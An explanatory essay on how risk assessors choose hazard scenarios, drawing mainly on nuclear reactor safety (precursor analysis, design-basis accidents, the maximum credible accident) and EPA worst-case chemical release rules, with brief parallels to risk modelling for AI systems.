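# Choosing hazard scenarios: past incidents, constructed worst cases and the search for what drives damage

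## What a hazard scenario is and why only a few can be studied

In a risk assessment, assessors try to work out which accidents a dangerous plant, substance or technology could cause and how much damage they would do. They can't study every possible accident, so someone has to choose a few. The choice matters because assessors who study a small leak will recommend different precautions from those who study an explosion. Nuclear engineers have argued about how to choose since the 1950s, and people who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour now face much the same problem.

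### Hazards, scenarios and consequences

Most of the vocabulary goes back to two American risk analysts. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? An answer to the first question is a scenario, meaning a described course of events from a first failure to its consequences. Write sᵢ for a scenario, pᵢ for its probability and xᵢ for the damage it does. Risk is then the whole list of such triplets:

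R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

The definition is still in use; a committee of the US National Academies adopted it in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), adding only the period over which the events might happen.

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a reactor core or a tank of chlorine, and it exists whether or not anyone is exposed to it. The same hazard can pose different risks. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, crossing the ocean is a great risk in a rowboat and a small one on a liner. In a footnote, they formally describe a hazard as the pairs of scenario and consequence (sᵢ, xᵢ) that remain when the probabilities are left out of a risk. Much of the dispute over choosing scenarios is about whether an assessor can safely leave those probabilities out.

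Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, later described how to build a scenario. The assessor first writes down what is supposed to happen, the "as planned" scenario. An initiating event is where events depart from that plan. The possibilities then branch according to whether each later safeguard works or fails, and every branch leads to an end state.

At a waterworks, the plan is for a driver to connect a hose, fill the chlorine tank and leave. The initiating event might be a split in the hose. A shut-off valve then closes or sticks, an alarm sounds or stays silent, and the wind carries the gas towards a school or an empty field. Each path through these branches is one scenario, and the damage at its end is the consequence. Damage often has several parts, and Kaplan's list includes people, property, the environment and reputation. To estimate the number of casualties, the assessor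 needs a hazard model, which calculates it from the size of the split, the wind speed and the number of people downwind.

The same terms apply to an AI system with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explicitly apply them to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, and they object to a shortcut they find common among AI developers, measuring what a system can do and treating the score as the risk. A score on a hacking test is an input to a risk estimate. The estimate itself has to state how much harm could occur and how likely it is, which also depends on who uses the system, against which target and by what route.

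### Why nobody can study them all

If a plant has ten components that matter for safety, and each can only work or fail, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. Twenty components give 1,048,576, and an analyst who spent one hour on each combination would need about 120 years, working around the clock. The true number of scenarios is much larger. Components can fail in different orders (more than 3.6 million for ten failures) or fail only partly, as when a valve sticks half open. The weather, the time of day and the operators' actions also vary. Kaplan and Garrick point out that even a simple entry such as "pipe break" is a category, covering breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage.

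Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government assessment of nuclear accidents, argued that the true list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so they would never trust the result, however careful the work. Kaplan and Garrick accept that the analysis is incomplete, but reply that a risk analysis of whatever a country builds in place of reactors would be incomplete too, so this can't count against reactors alone. They also add a category to the list for every scenario that nobody has thought of. They estimate its probability using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The evidence is that no such scenario has occurred in all the years of operation so far.

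This seems to solve only part of the problem. An analyst can learn something from accident-free years about how often unimagined accidents happen, but very little about how severe one would be. A builder needs to know the severity to decide how thick to make a wall.

Engineers search for scenarios both from the top down and from the bottom up. *Design Basis Accidents* (2009), a chapter from a Canadian course on reactor safety, illustrates both methods with a newly invented car. Working from the top down, the designer starts with the outcome to avoid, the death or injury of the occupant, and asks what could immediately cause it: a sudden stop, a fire, carbon monoxide. He then asks what could cause each of those, and so on down to a failed headlight. Working from the bottom up, he asks what happens if each part breaks. If the brake line leaks, can the handbrake stop the car? If the handbrake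 fails too, can the driver slow the car by shifting to a lower gear?

The chapter recommends using more than one method and warns that no combination guarantees a complete list, citing the *Titanic*, the *Hindenburg* and the chemical explosion at Flixborough. Kaplan calls finding scenarios part science and in large part art. One technique he recommends is to reverse the usual question and ask how one would make the thing fail if one wanted to. A long list still needs cutting. Carmakers fit seat belts to protect people in collisions with other vehicles, for example, but make no particular provision for someone driving into a lake.

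### How a reactor core stays cool

Much of the evidence concerns nuclear reactors, whose cores need cooling long after they are switched off. Fission heats the fuel in the core, and circulating water carries the heat away. In the common pressurised-water design, the water takes it to steam generators, whose steam drives the turbine. Shutting the reactor down stops the chain reaction, but the fragments left over from fission are still radioactive and keep producing heat. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* puts this heat at roughly 7% of the earlier power immediately after shutdown, about 2% within an hour and 1% within a day. A reactor that was running at 1,000 megawatts therefore still gives off about 70 megawatts at the moment it stops. The nuclear engineer Touran (2011) calculates that in a large plant even 1% comes to 30 megawatts.

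In a loss-of-coolant accident, water escapes through a break or an open valve faster than the normal supply can replace it. Without enough water, the fuel can overheat, melt its metal cladding and release radioactive material. To prevent this, emergency pumps draw on a large outdoor tank, which empties in 30 to 45 minutes, and then recirculate the spilled water from the basement, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Safety Issues with Pressurized Water Reactors* (2008). A training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists the containment, the strong building around the reactor and its cooling circuit, as the third barrier against a release, after the cladding and the closed cooling circuit itself.

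"Loss-of-coolant accident", too, names a category of accidents. An older definition, NRC's *Loss of coolant accident (LOCA)* (2007), covers every break up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe in the system, so an engineer has to choose which one to analyse.

### What the choice decides

The choice of scenario affects how a plant is built. Jules Horowitz Reactor's *Loss-Of-Coolant Accident* explains that the builders of this French research reactor use such an accident to design the emergency water injection, the mechanical parts of the cooling circuit and the containment. In other cases, the choice determines how far from a plant the authorities plan to evacuate people, whether a regulator grants a licence, or whether a company may release a product. A scenario that suits one of these purposes can be useless for another.

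A scenario used to decide how strong a wall must be doesn't have to be realistic, so long as it is severe enough, because only the greatest load matters. *Design Basis Accidents* reports that designers of containments for American-type reactors long assumed that a prescribed fraction of the core's radioactive material escapes into the containment building and that the pressure stays at the design value for 24 hours, whatever the details of the particular reactor. If the containment holds, hardly any of that material gets out, so the scenario is of little use to an evacuation planner. The planner needs a scenario in which the containment leaks or fails, with a time of release, a wind direction and a map of where people live.

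In licensing, the regulator must also be able to check the applicant's work and defend its decision. Designers must show that a plant can withstand a fixed list of "design-basis accidents". Touzet and colleagues outline a similar process for advanced AI, in which developers would model the scenarios, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the estimated harm with preset limits before certifying a system for deployment.

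Software testing needs a different kind of scenario. In *Guidelines for the Verification and Validation of Expert System Software* (1995), Mirsky, Hayes and Miller collected the scenarios used in 39 validations of nuclear software. The tests they describe are realistic situations, chosen because they are known to be hard, within the range of conditions the program is meant to handle. An accident far outside that range might be a good test of a containment, but it would not show whether the program does its ordinary job. They found no industry standard for how many scenarios to use or of which type. They wrote their own selection rules and tried them on two expert systems (an early form of AI built from hand-written rules). The rules worked, provided an experienced nuclear engineer made the final choice.

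### The worst accident, the likeliest accident and the expected harm

People also misunderstand each other because they are asking different questions. One may want to know the worst that can happen, another which accident is most likely, and a third how much harm to expect in total. An invented plant with only three possible accidents shows how different the answers can be.

| Accident | Chance per year | Damage | Chance × damage |
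|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak | 1 in 10 | €100,000 | €10,000 |
| Fire | 1 in 200 | €10 million | €50,000 |
| Full release | 1 in 100,000 | €1 billion | €10,000 |

The leak is the most likely accident, and the full release is the worst. The expected harm, which is the sum of the last column, is €70,000 a year, and most of it comes from the fire. An assessor who studied only one scenario could justify choosing any of the three, depending on the question. The ranking by expected harm is also sensitive to the estimated probabilities. If the true chance of a full release were 1 in 10,000, that accident alone would contribute €100,000 a year, more than the fire.

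Kaplan and Garrick think that defining risk as probability times consequence is misleading. By that measure, the leak and the full release in the table are the same risk, at €10,000 a year each, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. They prefer a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. For the invented plant, the chance in any year of at least €100,000 in damage is about 10.5%, falling to 0.5% for €10 million and 0.001% for €1 billion. Where the probabilities are uncertain, they want a family of curves.

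"The worst that can happen" can mean two things. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, a set of Norwegian university lecture slides, define the worst-case scenario as the one with the highest consequence that is physically possible, regardless of likelihood. The worst credible scenario is the most damaging one that is still plausible. *Design Basis Accidents* makes fun of confusing the two with the example of a backyard swimming pool, which holds enough water to drown hundreds of people, though there is no credible way to deliver the right amount to each. Deciding what is credible (likely enough to be worth designing or planning for) is easy for a pool, but for a reactor it is often the hardest part of the job, and experts disagree about whether anyone can do it without estimating a probability.

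### Four ways of choosing

There are four main positions on how to pick the scenarios:

- Start from incidents that have already happened, and replay them either as they occurred or with stated changes.
- Construct a worst case out of deliberately severe assumptions, whether or not anything like it has ever occurred, and require the plant or system to cope with it.
- Vary the inputs of the hazard model to find the values that give the greatest damage (the peak damage) and the input that matters most to it, and build the scenario around those.
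- List as many scenarios as possible, estimate a probability and a consequence for each, and let the whole weighted list guide the decision.

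## The case for starting from past incidents

Nobody can call an incident impossible if it has already happened. Assessors often have to put much of their effort into defending the credibility of an invented scenario, but with a real incident they can go straight to asking whether it could happen again and what it would do. A real incident also includes what the people on site did, some of which is hard to invent.

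In March 1975, an engineer at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to check a wall seal for air leaks, and the flame set fire to the cables. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), one reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems, and the operators had to cool it with pumps meant for other jobs. Analysts working through a list of components would probably have given each cooling system its own small chance of failing, and few would have considered a fire started by a candle. At other American plants, a build-up of oyster shells disabled a heat exchanger, water from an air-conditioning vent shorted a control-room panel, and three emergency water pumps wouldn't start automatically because nobody had installed the fuses.

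This matters even for analysts who already have long lists of possible accidents. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, report that 30% of American precursors between 2000 and 2010 were missing from the NRC's own listings of accident sequences. (A precursor is an incident that could have become a serious accident had more gone wrong.)

Investigators can also check a past incident in detail. They can take the valve apart, read the logs and interview the operators. The plant's owner can then correct their findings, whereas an owner who objects to an invented scenario can only argue about its assumptions. The NRC gives owners 30 days to comment on its analysis of a precursor.

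### Precursor analysis, step by step

Most incidents end well, so an assessor who replays one exactly as it happened will usually find little damage. In precursor analysis, the analyst instead keeps the failures that occurred and calculates how likely it was that further failures would lead to reactor core damage.

A review committee recommended this kind of study to the NRC in 1978. The agency set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, and released its first major report in June 1982, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The procedure is roughly this:

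1. Screen the event reports that plants must send to the regulator, and drop those with no real bearing on core damage.
2. Establish everything that was broken or out of service, including equipment that nobody happened to need that day.
3. Take the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, a systematic listing of accident sequences with their estimated frequencies. Set the probability of each failure that occurred to 1, and leave everything else at its usual probability.
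4. Give credit for repairs and substitute equipment, but only if the equipment, the procedure and the training existed at the time.
5. Calculate the chance of core damage.

Suppose that an invented plant loses power from the grid, and that one of its two backup generators fails to start. Both failures happened, so the analyst sets both to certain. The other generator did start, but generators of its kind fail 1 time in 50. If it had failed, the staff would still have had some hours to restore power from somewhere, and they don't manage this in time in 1 case out of 10. The chance that this incident would have ended in core damage is then

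1/50 × 1/10 = 1/500 = 0.002

The analyst can multiply the two numbers only if the failures are independent, and often they aren't. If the first generator failed because of bad fuel and the second draws on the same tank, the second might fail 1 time in 5 rather than 1 in 50, and the answer rises tenfold to 0.02. The storm that brought down the power lines might also block the road for the repair crew. In 1971 both emergency generators at the Robinson plant in South Carolina failed in a test, after workers had moved both generators' oil-pressure switches to a nearby wall. Wheatley and colleagues note that how analysts treat such common causes has a large effect on the results and differs between countries.

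Sometimes nothing has set off an accident, but a safety system turns out to have been broken for weeks. The analyst then calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. In one of the NRC's examples of overlapping outages, one generator can't run for 15 days, and the other is down for maintenance for 7 of those days. The analyst separately calculates the increase in risk for the 8 days with one generator out and the 7 days with both out, then adds the results.

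The NRC's usual threshold for a precursor is a chance of one in a million. It calls a precursor important if the chance is one in 10,000 or higher and significant if it is one in 1,000 or higher, and it reports significant precursors to Congress.

### What American plants have come close to

The NRC lists 57 significant precursors between 1969 and 2002, and none since. The first Browns Ferry reactor has the highest figure. A few of the others show how different the causes can be:

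| Plant and year | What went wrong | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 1, 1975 | Cable fire disabled the emergency cooling systems | 0.4 |
| Rancho Seco, 1978 | Instruments lost power, and false readings hid that a steam generator was drying out | 0.3 |
| Turkey Point 3, 1974 | All three emergency feedwater pumps failed to start in a test | 0.03 |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Damaged reactor vessel lid, with doubts about two emergency systems | 0.006 |
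| Catawba 2, 1996 | Grid power lost in a storm, and one backup generator failed to connect | 0.002 |

The Catawba incident and its result were close to those in the invented example. Both generators started, but a breaker failed to close, and one of the two emergency circuits had no power for 2 hours and 25 minutes.

Inspections at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found several faults on different dates. Nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel had cracked and leaked, and the lid had deteriorated. If the lid had given way, water would have poured out of the reactor, and the emergency pumps would eventually have had to recirculate it from the basement. But debris might have clogged the screen in front of the basement intake, and the high-pressure pumps might have deteriorated while recirculating. An inspector who looked at each fault separately could easily have underrated the danger,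 which came from their combination. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 6 in 1,000.

The plant appears on the list seven times. In one entry, from 1977, a relief valve stuck open, as another did 18 months later at Three Mile Island. Wheatley and colleagues point out that every major nuclear accident had such forerunners, which is perhaps the best practical argument for studying incidents.

Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 event reports for 2024. Screening removed 141, and 9 of the remaining 24 proved to be precursors. An inspection revealed a tenth. The programme identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, its lowest total for any ten-year period. Two of the 74, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the combined risk. An assessor choosing scenarios for a safety review should therefore probably spend more time on those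 two than on most of the others together.

Analysts can also add the results up to estimate how often cores are damaged:

core damage frequency ≈ (sum of the chances for all precursors) / (reactor-years of operation)

If a fleet has had ten precursors at 0.002 each and one at 0.08 in 1,000 reactor-years, the sum is 0.1 and the estimate is 1 per 10,000 reactor-years. Precursors are far more numerous than accidents, which gives this method an advantage over counting accidents. Wheatley and colleagues count five damaged cores at commercial plants in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 3.3 per 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 10, which is too wide to show whether safety has improved. Using precursors, they find that the American rate fell by about a factor of 100 after Three Mile Island, and they estimate the average since 1980 at about 0.6 per 10,000. They warn that this may miss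 part of the risk from rare accidents beyond what designers planned for.

The method still depends partly on the analyst's imagination. Analysts take the failures that occurred from the incident record, but they take the further failures that would have turned it into an accident from the existing list of accident sequences. The calculation therefore omits any sequence missing from that list, unless the incident itself exposed the gap.

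### Replays that change the incident

Gordon Woo, who analyses natural catastrophe risk for the insurance industry, has proposed a looser way of varying past incidents. After a disaster, people tend to ask how it could have gone better, which psychologists call an upward counterfactual. Woo recommends asking how it could have been worse, a downward counterfactual. The analyst changes one circumstance, such as the time of day or the wind direction, works out the new damage, and repeats the process.

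The 2011 tsunami in Japan flooded two neighbouring nuclear plants, Fukushima Daiichi and Fukushima Daini. Three cores melted at Daiichi. At Daini, one of the four outside power lines survived, and with that power and outstanding work by its staff, the plant avoided core damage. In a downward counterfactual of this event, the fourth line fails too.

Hydrologists have long done something similar with rain. In storm transposition, they take a storm that fell on one river basin and move it to another, usually to find out whether a dam there would withstand it. A record storm that fell on an empty valley may have missed a town 50 kilometres away only by chance. The new location must have a climate that could produce the same kind of storm, and hydrologists must adjust the rainfall for mountains and for the moisture in the air. Within those limits, one storm gives useful scenarios for many basins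 that have never had one like it.

Tixier, Hallowell and Rajagopalan (2016), in *Construction Safety Risk Modeling and Simulation*, show how much a small shift in time or place can matter. They used 814 injury reports from industrial building sites, for which a team of seven researchers had recorded both the actual injury and the worst that could have happened after such a shift. In one report, a hammer fell two levels down a scaffold and scratched a welder's arm, which needed only first aid. With a small shift, the hammer would have hit his head. The team's rule was to take the more cautious of the plausible outcomes, so they recorded permanent disablement rather than death. That raises the score on the study's severity scale from 48 to 1,024.

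Tixier and colleagues then added up the scores for each feature of the work and divided the total by how often workers encounter it. Based on actual injuries, steel reinforcing bars scored slightly worse than machinery, at 76 against 67. Based on the worst plausible outcome, machinery scored far worse, at 3,159 against 251. A safety manager with time to address only one of them would choose differently depending on which score they used.

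These second scores are judgements. The team tried to make them reliable by requiring 95% agreement between coders and leaving the field blank wherever an answer would have been speculation. A later study found that the judgements matched the amount of energy present in each situation, which is a reliable predictor of the worst outcome. But the data only included accidents that had injured someone. If the hammer had missed the welder, there would have been no injury report, although the danger would have been the same.

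The more an analyst changes a real incident, the less the fact that it happened supports the resulting scenario. One change is usually easy to defend, but after six the scenario is more or less an invention, and the analyst has to defend it as one. Precursor analysis attaches a probability to each added failure, whereas a downward counterfactual has no probability unless somebody estimates it separately.

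### Missing reports, repaired plants and new technology

An assessor can only replay incidents that somebody wrote down. American reporting is among the most open in the world, but it has gaps. The precursor that inspectors found in 2024 was a failed emergency generator at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, and the owner had filed no event report for it. The NRC says plants don't usually file one when a single unit of a duplicated system fails. It also thinks its precursor counts for the 1970s and 1980s are too low, because analysts at the time usually excluded equipment failures that left a working backup.

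The gaps are larger internationally. The International Atomic Energy Agency holds about 4,000 incident reports, but countries differ in what they send, and only regulators and research institutions can see them. The operators' association restricts its database to members. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues therefore built a public collection of about 900 events from more than 1,000 documents, described in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (2018). Of the events relevant to core damage at power plants, 55% come from North America, which has 29% of the world's operating experience. Eastern Europe has 9% of these events and 15% of the experience. The collection thus has about three times as many of these events per year of operation for North America as for Eastern Europe.

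The higher number of reports from North America is more likely due to American regulators publishing more than to reactors there being three times as dangerous. The group's precursor estimates put the historical risk in Eastern Europe at about twice the American level, even without Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. An assessor who picks scenarios from the collection will get mostly American ones, and may wrongly conclude that the countries with the fewest reports are the safest.

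Another problem is that the official severity scale runs from 0 to 7, but a near miss can't score above 3, however close it came to disaster. Wheatley and colleagues calculate that an incident with more than a 10% chance of becoming a level 7 disaster should be rated 6. Anyone who picks the highest-rated incidents from a database will therefore miss some of the closest calls.

Past incidents also go out of date, because owners repair what went wrong. The NRC analysed incidents from 1982 and 1983 after some 13 or 14 years, and acknowledged that changes to the plants might have made some of them much less likely or even impossible. In *Transmittal of Preliminary ASP Analysis of Palo Verde 2 Event*, a letter about a 1993 incident, the NRC likewise noted that its basic calculations didn't yet include some of the safety equipment and procedures that plants had recently added. Leaving out a working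 backup would tend to make the estimated risk too high.

I would keep an incident as a scenario even after someone has fixed its cause. A plant that bans candles has removed what started the Browns Ferry fire, but the cables of several safety systems may still run through one room, where a different fire could reach them all. A useful replay keeps that weakness and changes the trigger. The assessor has to run it on the plant as it is now, because the published probabilities describe the plant on the day of the incident.

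Past incidents are harder to use when the technology changes. Wheatley and colleagues argue that incidents from many plants can be pooled because most existing reactors belong to the same generation, come from a few manufacturers and face similar dangers. That argument doesn't cover a new type of reactor. Similarly, a new AI system may have abilities that no system in past AI incidents had.

### Accidents that haven't happened yet

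The most serious objection is that some possible accidents have no forerunner on record. Past experience can still limit how frequent they are. Suppose a certain type of accident has a chance p of happening in any reactor-year. The chance of seeing none in n reactor-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the value of p at which this falls to 5%, since a larger p would make the clean record too much of a coincidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the answer is

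p ≈ 3/n

*Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, a page from the industry's trade body, the World Nuclear Association, gives the world total as more than 20,000 reactor-years of operation. By the rule of three, an accident type that has never occurred in 20,000 reactor-years may still occur at a rate of up to 3/20,000, or 1.5 per 10,000 reactor-years. With about 440 reactors running, there could be up to 0.066 such accidents a year, or one every 15 years.

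This is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. But 20,000 reactor-years without a given accident is weaker evidence than it sounds. The same trade body says that European authorities require new designs to have a core damage frequency of no more than 1 in a million per year. Confirming that figure from an accident-free record alone would take 3 million reactor-years, or about 6,800 years with today's fleet. For a new design with 50 reactor-years behind it, the bound is 6% a year, which is too high to be reassuring. The rule also assumes that every reactor-year carries the same risk, so if half of them come from reactors that could never have had the accident, the bound doubles.

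### How large can the losses get?

The rule of three puts no limit on the damage. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, tried to learn something about size from the losses already on record. They used a database compiled by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool from archives, newspapers and press reports. It has 99 events at nuclear facilities between 1952 and 2009 that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage. The losses follow a power law:

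Pr(loss ≥ S) = C/S^μ, with μ ≈ 0.7

Here C is a constant, and μ determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. When μ is 0.7, a loss ten times as large is only about five times as rare (10^0.7 ≈ 5). Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Because the damage grows faster than the probability falls, a few huge losses make up most of the total. If the law held for losses of any size, the average loss would be infinite.

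Sornette and colleagues compared this with the curve from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. They concluded that events costing more than a billion dollars were about 100 times as frequent as the study had estimated. They also compared periods within the record and found that after Chernobyl, incidents fell from 3.6 a year to slightly more than 2, but the share that became very large didn't detectably change. They take this to mean that the industry had become better at preventing incidents but not much better at stopping them from growing.

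To explain the gap, they treat an accident as a chain of steps. After each step, the accident continues with probability β, and the next step adds Λ times as much damage as the one before. The official curve is fitted by β = 0.90 and Λ = 1.05, and the recorded losses by β = 0.95 and Λ = 1.10. An accident would get through 50 steps about 0.5% of the time if β is 0.90, and 7.7% of the time if it is 0.95. If accidents do grow this way, a small error in judging how well each barrier works leads to a large error in the estimated risk of disaster.

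How far to trust this depends mainly on the data, and most of the criticism of the data comes from the same research group. Sornette and colleagues call the database non-standard and not reliable enough for policy recommendations. It mixes different kinds of facility from six decades. Sornette and Kröger later helped Wheatley build the open database, which that team describes as considerably larger than Sovacool's and of much higher quality. The team also shows that cost is a poor measure of danger, because a minor fault can cost a lot if the plant stays shut for a long time, while a near miss may cost almost nothing.

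The better data support one of the two conclusions more than the other. Losses are still heavy-tailed, with Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima dominating the total. The claim that official analysis badly underestimates risk looks weaker, at least for recent American plants, because the group's precursor estimate of how often cores are damaged is close to current official estimates. That comparison covers only the frequency of core damage, not its cost. Wheatley and colleagues assume a cost of about $100 billion per accident and a frequency of 1 per 10,000 reactor-years, which gives $10 million per reactor-year, or 0.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour for a large reactor. The $100 billion is the least reliable number in that calculation because, with a heavy tail, one accident larger than any so far could raise it several times over.

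## The case for constructing a worst case

Past losses put no ceiling on the next one, and a new technology has hardly any past. An assessor who constructs a worst case can work without an accident record and without probabilities. She builds a scenario out of deliberately severe assumptions, argues that it is at least as damaging as every other scenario in its class, and checks whether the plant can cope with it. Let x(s) be the damage that scenario s does, b the bounding scenario and L the most damage anyone is prepared to accept. If

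x(s) ≤ x(b) for every s in the class, and x(b) ≤ L

then every scenario in the class stays within L, including the ones nobody has thought of.

Suppose the chlorine tank at a waterworks holds 10 tonnes. No accident, whether a split hose, a stuck valve or a lorry collision, can release more than that. If losing all of it on the worst possible night would not harm the town, the assessor doesn't have to list the ways the tank might fail. The assessor can replace Kaplan and Garrick's endless list with the single claim that no other scenario would be worse, which an outsider can check.

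Severe assumptions also leave a margin for error. If the assessor assumes that all the chlorine escapes, when no more than a third could, she can underestimate the harm per tonne by a factor of three without underestimating the total harm.

Early nuclear engineers had a further reason to avoid probabilities. *Making the accident hypothetical*, Goumri's history of reactor safety, quotes Jean Bourgeois, who led the French reactor safety subcommittee. He told a 1955 conference in Geneva that a tiny probability multiplied by enormous damage approaches 0 × ∞, which has no definite value. Even when engineers can't calculate the expected harm, they can calculate whether a steel shell would hold.

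### From empty land to the maximum credible accident

In 1950, advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, dealt with the worst case by keeping people away from it. They imagined a huge release from a reactor with no containment and set the radius of the empty zone around it at

R = 0.01 √P

with R in miles and P in kilowatts of heat. A reactor of 3,000 megawatts, typical of later power stations, would have needed an empty circle 17 miles in radius, or about 940 square miles. Power companies wanted to build near their customers. In the mid-1950s, the advisers accepted sites at Shippingport and Indian Point that broke the rule, because those reactors would have containments. Someone then had to decide which accident a containment should be able to hold.

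The Commission's 1957 study, WASH-740, estimated the damage that a severe reactor accident could cause. Its analysts at Brookhaven National Laboratory assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, about 30 miles from a city of a million people. In their worst case, half of the radioactive material in the core escaped as fine particles, no containment stopped it, and the weather was unfavourable. They estimated 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. When analysts repeated the exercise in 1964–65 for the larger reactors then on order, the figures rose to as many as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion. The Commission withheld that revision until 1973.

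Experts at the time put the chance of such an accident between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor-year. Multiplying these chances by 3,400 deaths gives an expected toll of 0.034 to 0.0000034 deaths per reactor-year. A regulator could have justified almost any decision with a range that wide, which is good evidence that these probabilities were useless for choosing a site.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the Commission's panel of outside experts, drew that conclusion in *Reactor Site Criteria* (1960), a letter to the Commission's chairman, John McCone. The committee rejected a proposal to tolerate reactor accidents so long as they did no more damage than accidents in other industries, because it lacked "sufficient information on the probability of reactor accidents". It added that nuclear power didn't yet meet an economic need, so the public had little reason to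 accept even ordinary industrial risks.

The committee asked each owner to analyse his own reactor and site, and compared the result with a "generalized accident" of its own:

1. All the noble gases in the core, about half of the halogens (the group that includes iodine) and 1% of the solids escape into the outermost building.
2. The building stays intact and leaks at the rate its designers intended and tests confirmed.
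3. The weather disperses the leak poorly.
4. No member of the public may receive more than about 25 rem to the whole body, or 200 to 300 rads to the thyroid.

The committee was considering a limit of 4 million man-rem on the combined dose to people in nearby cities, equivalent to 10 rem each for 400,000 people. It also had a harsher check, that nobody in those cities should receive more than 200 rem, a dose that can cause radiation sickness, if the outer building failed completely.

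The committee admitted that the basis for all this was weak. It called the generalized accident an arbitrary artifact, useful only as an aid to judgement and too severe for some reactors, and it asked the Commission to keep the numbers out of its regulations. It did rely on one rough judgement of probability, that serious accidents were very unlikely. It also wanted novel reactors built at isolated sites until engineers had more experience with them. This somewhat weakens the claim that a constructed worst case suits new technology, since the committee trusted its own only for reactors that people already understood.

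The Commission issued numerical guidelines the next year anyway. According to Goumri, they limited the dose to 25 rem for the whole body and 300 rem for the thyroid in the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident that experts thought worth planning for. Experts mostly judged credibility by counting failures. They usually considered an accident credible if it needed only one failure or error, but might not if it needed more than three or four independent ones.

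The number of independent failures is a rough substitute for a probability. If each failure has a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of three happening together is one in a million. If each has a 1 in 10 chance, it is 1 in 1,000, and calling such an accident incredible would be reckless. Clifford Beck, who led the work on the guidelines, had admitted in 1959 that nobody could define a credible accident objectively or be sure of having examined them all. The British engineer Frank Reginald Farmer later attacked the word "credible".

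### The design-basis accident and the single failure

In licensing, the maximum credible accident later became the design-basis accident. From the early 1970s, American rules also specified how much equipment the analyst had to assume was broken. The traditional calculation for a loss-of-coolant accident goes roughly like this:

1. The largest pipe in the cooling circuit breaks completely and at once.
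2. The plant has only one source of electricity, either the grid or its own generators, whichever is worse.
3. One further piece of emergency equipment fails, and the analyst has to pick the failure that does the most harm.
4. The physical inputs are pessimistic. For example, the analyst adds 20% to the standard figure for decay heat.
5. The fuel cladding must nevertheless stay below 1,204°C.

The third step has the greatest effect on what companies build. If one pump can cool the core, the plant needs at least two. If both pumps depend on the same generator, its failure stops both, and the rules count everything that follows from one cause as a single failure. The plant therefore also needs a second generator with its own wiring. An engineer can work this out without knowing how often pumps or generators fail.

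The rule doesn't cover two independent failures, however likely, and the analyst has to notice shared causes. At the Robinson plant, an analyst with only the original drawings would have missed the relocated oil-pressure switches and assumed that one generator survived. The rule also helped focus attention on the largest break, which critics later linked to the neglect of small ones.

Since 1988, the NRC has also accepted realistic calculations of the cooling, provided the applicant states how uncertain the results are. The scenario still includes the pipe break and the single failure, so it remains a constructed worst case even if the calculations are no longer deliberately pessimistic.

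### A worst-case chemical release, step by step

A US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule, in place since 1996, requires owners of chemical sites with a large enough stock of a listed substance to calculate how far away a worst-case release could cause harm. In most cases, they must also analyse a more likely "alternative release".

| Input for a toxic gas | Worst-case release | Alternative release |
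|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Everything in the largest vessel or pipe | What a more likely accident would release, such as a split hose |
| Release time | 10 minutes | Whatever fits the accident |
| Wind | 1.5 metres per second | 3 metres per second, or typical for the site |
| Atmosphere | Very stable, as on a clear, calm night | Neutral, or typical for the site |
| Safeguards that count | Passive ones only, such as an enclosure | Active ones too, such as a shut-off valve |

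The 10-tonne chlorine tank would therefore empty at 1 tonne a minute. If the owner has written procedures that keep it half full, he may assume that only 5 tonnes escape. He also has to consider smaller tanks, because gas from one under higher pressure or nearer the fence might reach further into the town. He may assume milder weather only if he can show that conditions at the site were never that bad in the previous three years.

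A simple formula for a gas released at ground level shows how much the weather matters. The concentration directly downwind is

C = Q / (π u σ_y σ_z)

where Q is the release rate, u the wind speed, and σ_y and σ_z measure how far the cloud has spread sideways and upwards. Halving the wind speed from 3 to 1.5 metres per second doubles the concentration. In very stable air the cloud also spreads much less. With standard textbook values for open country, the product σ_y σ_z is about six times smaller at a distance of one kilometre than in neutral air. Together, the two weather assumptions raise the concentration there about twelvefold. Chlorine is heavier than air and needs a more complicated hazard model, but slow wind and stable air make matters worse for it too.

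The owner then finds the distance at which the gas has thinned to a concentration set for that substance, draws a circle with that radius and estimates how many people live inside. The result partly determines how strictly the EPA regulates the site. The lightest requirements apply if the circle reaches no homes or other public places, no release in the past five years has seriously affected anyone outside the site, and the owner has coordinated with the local emergency services.

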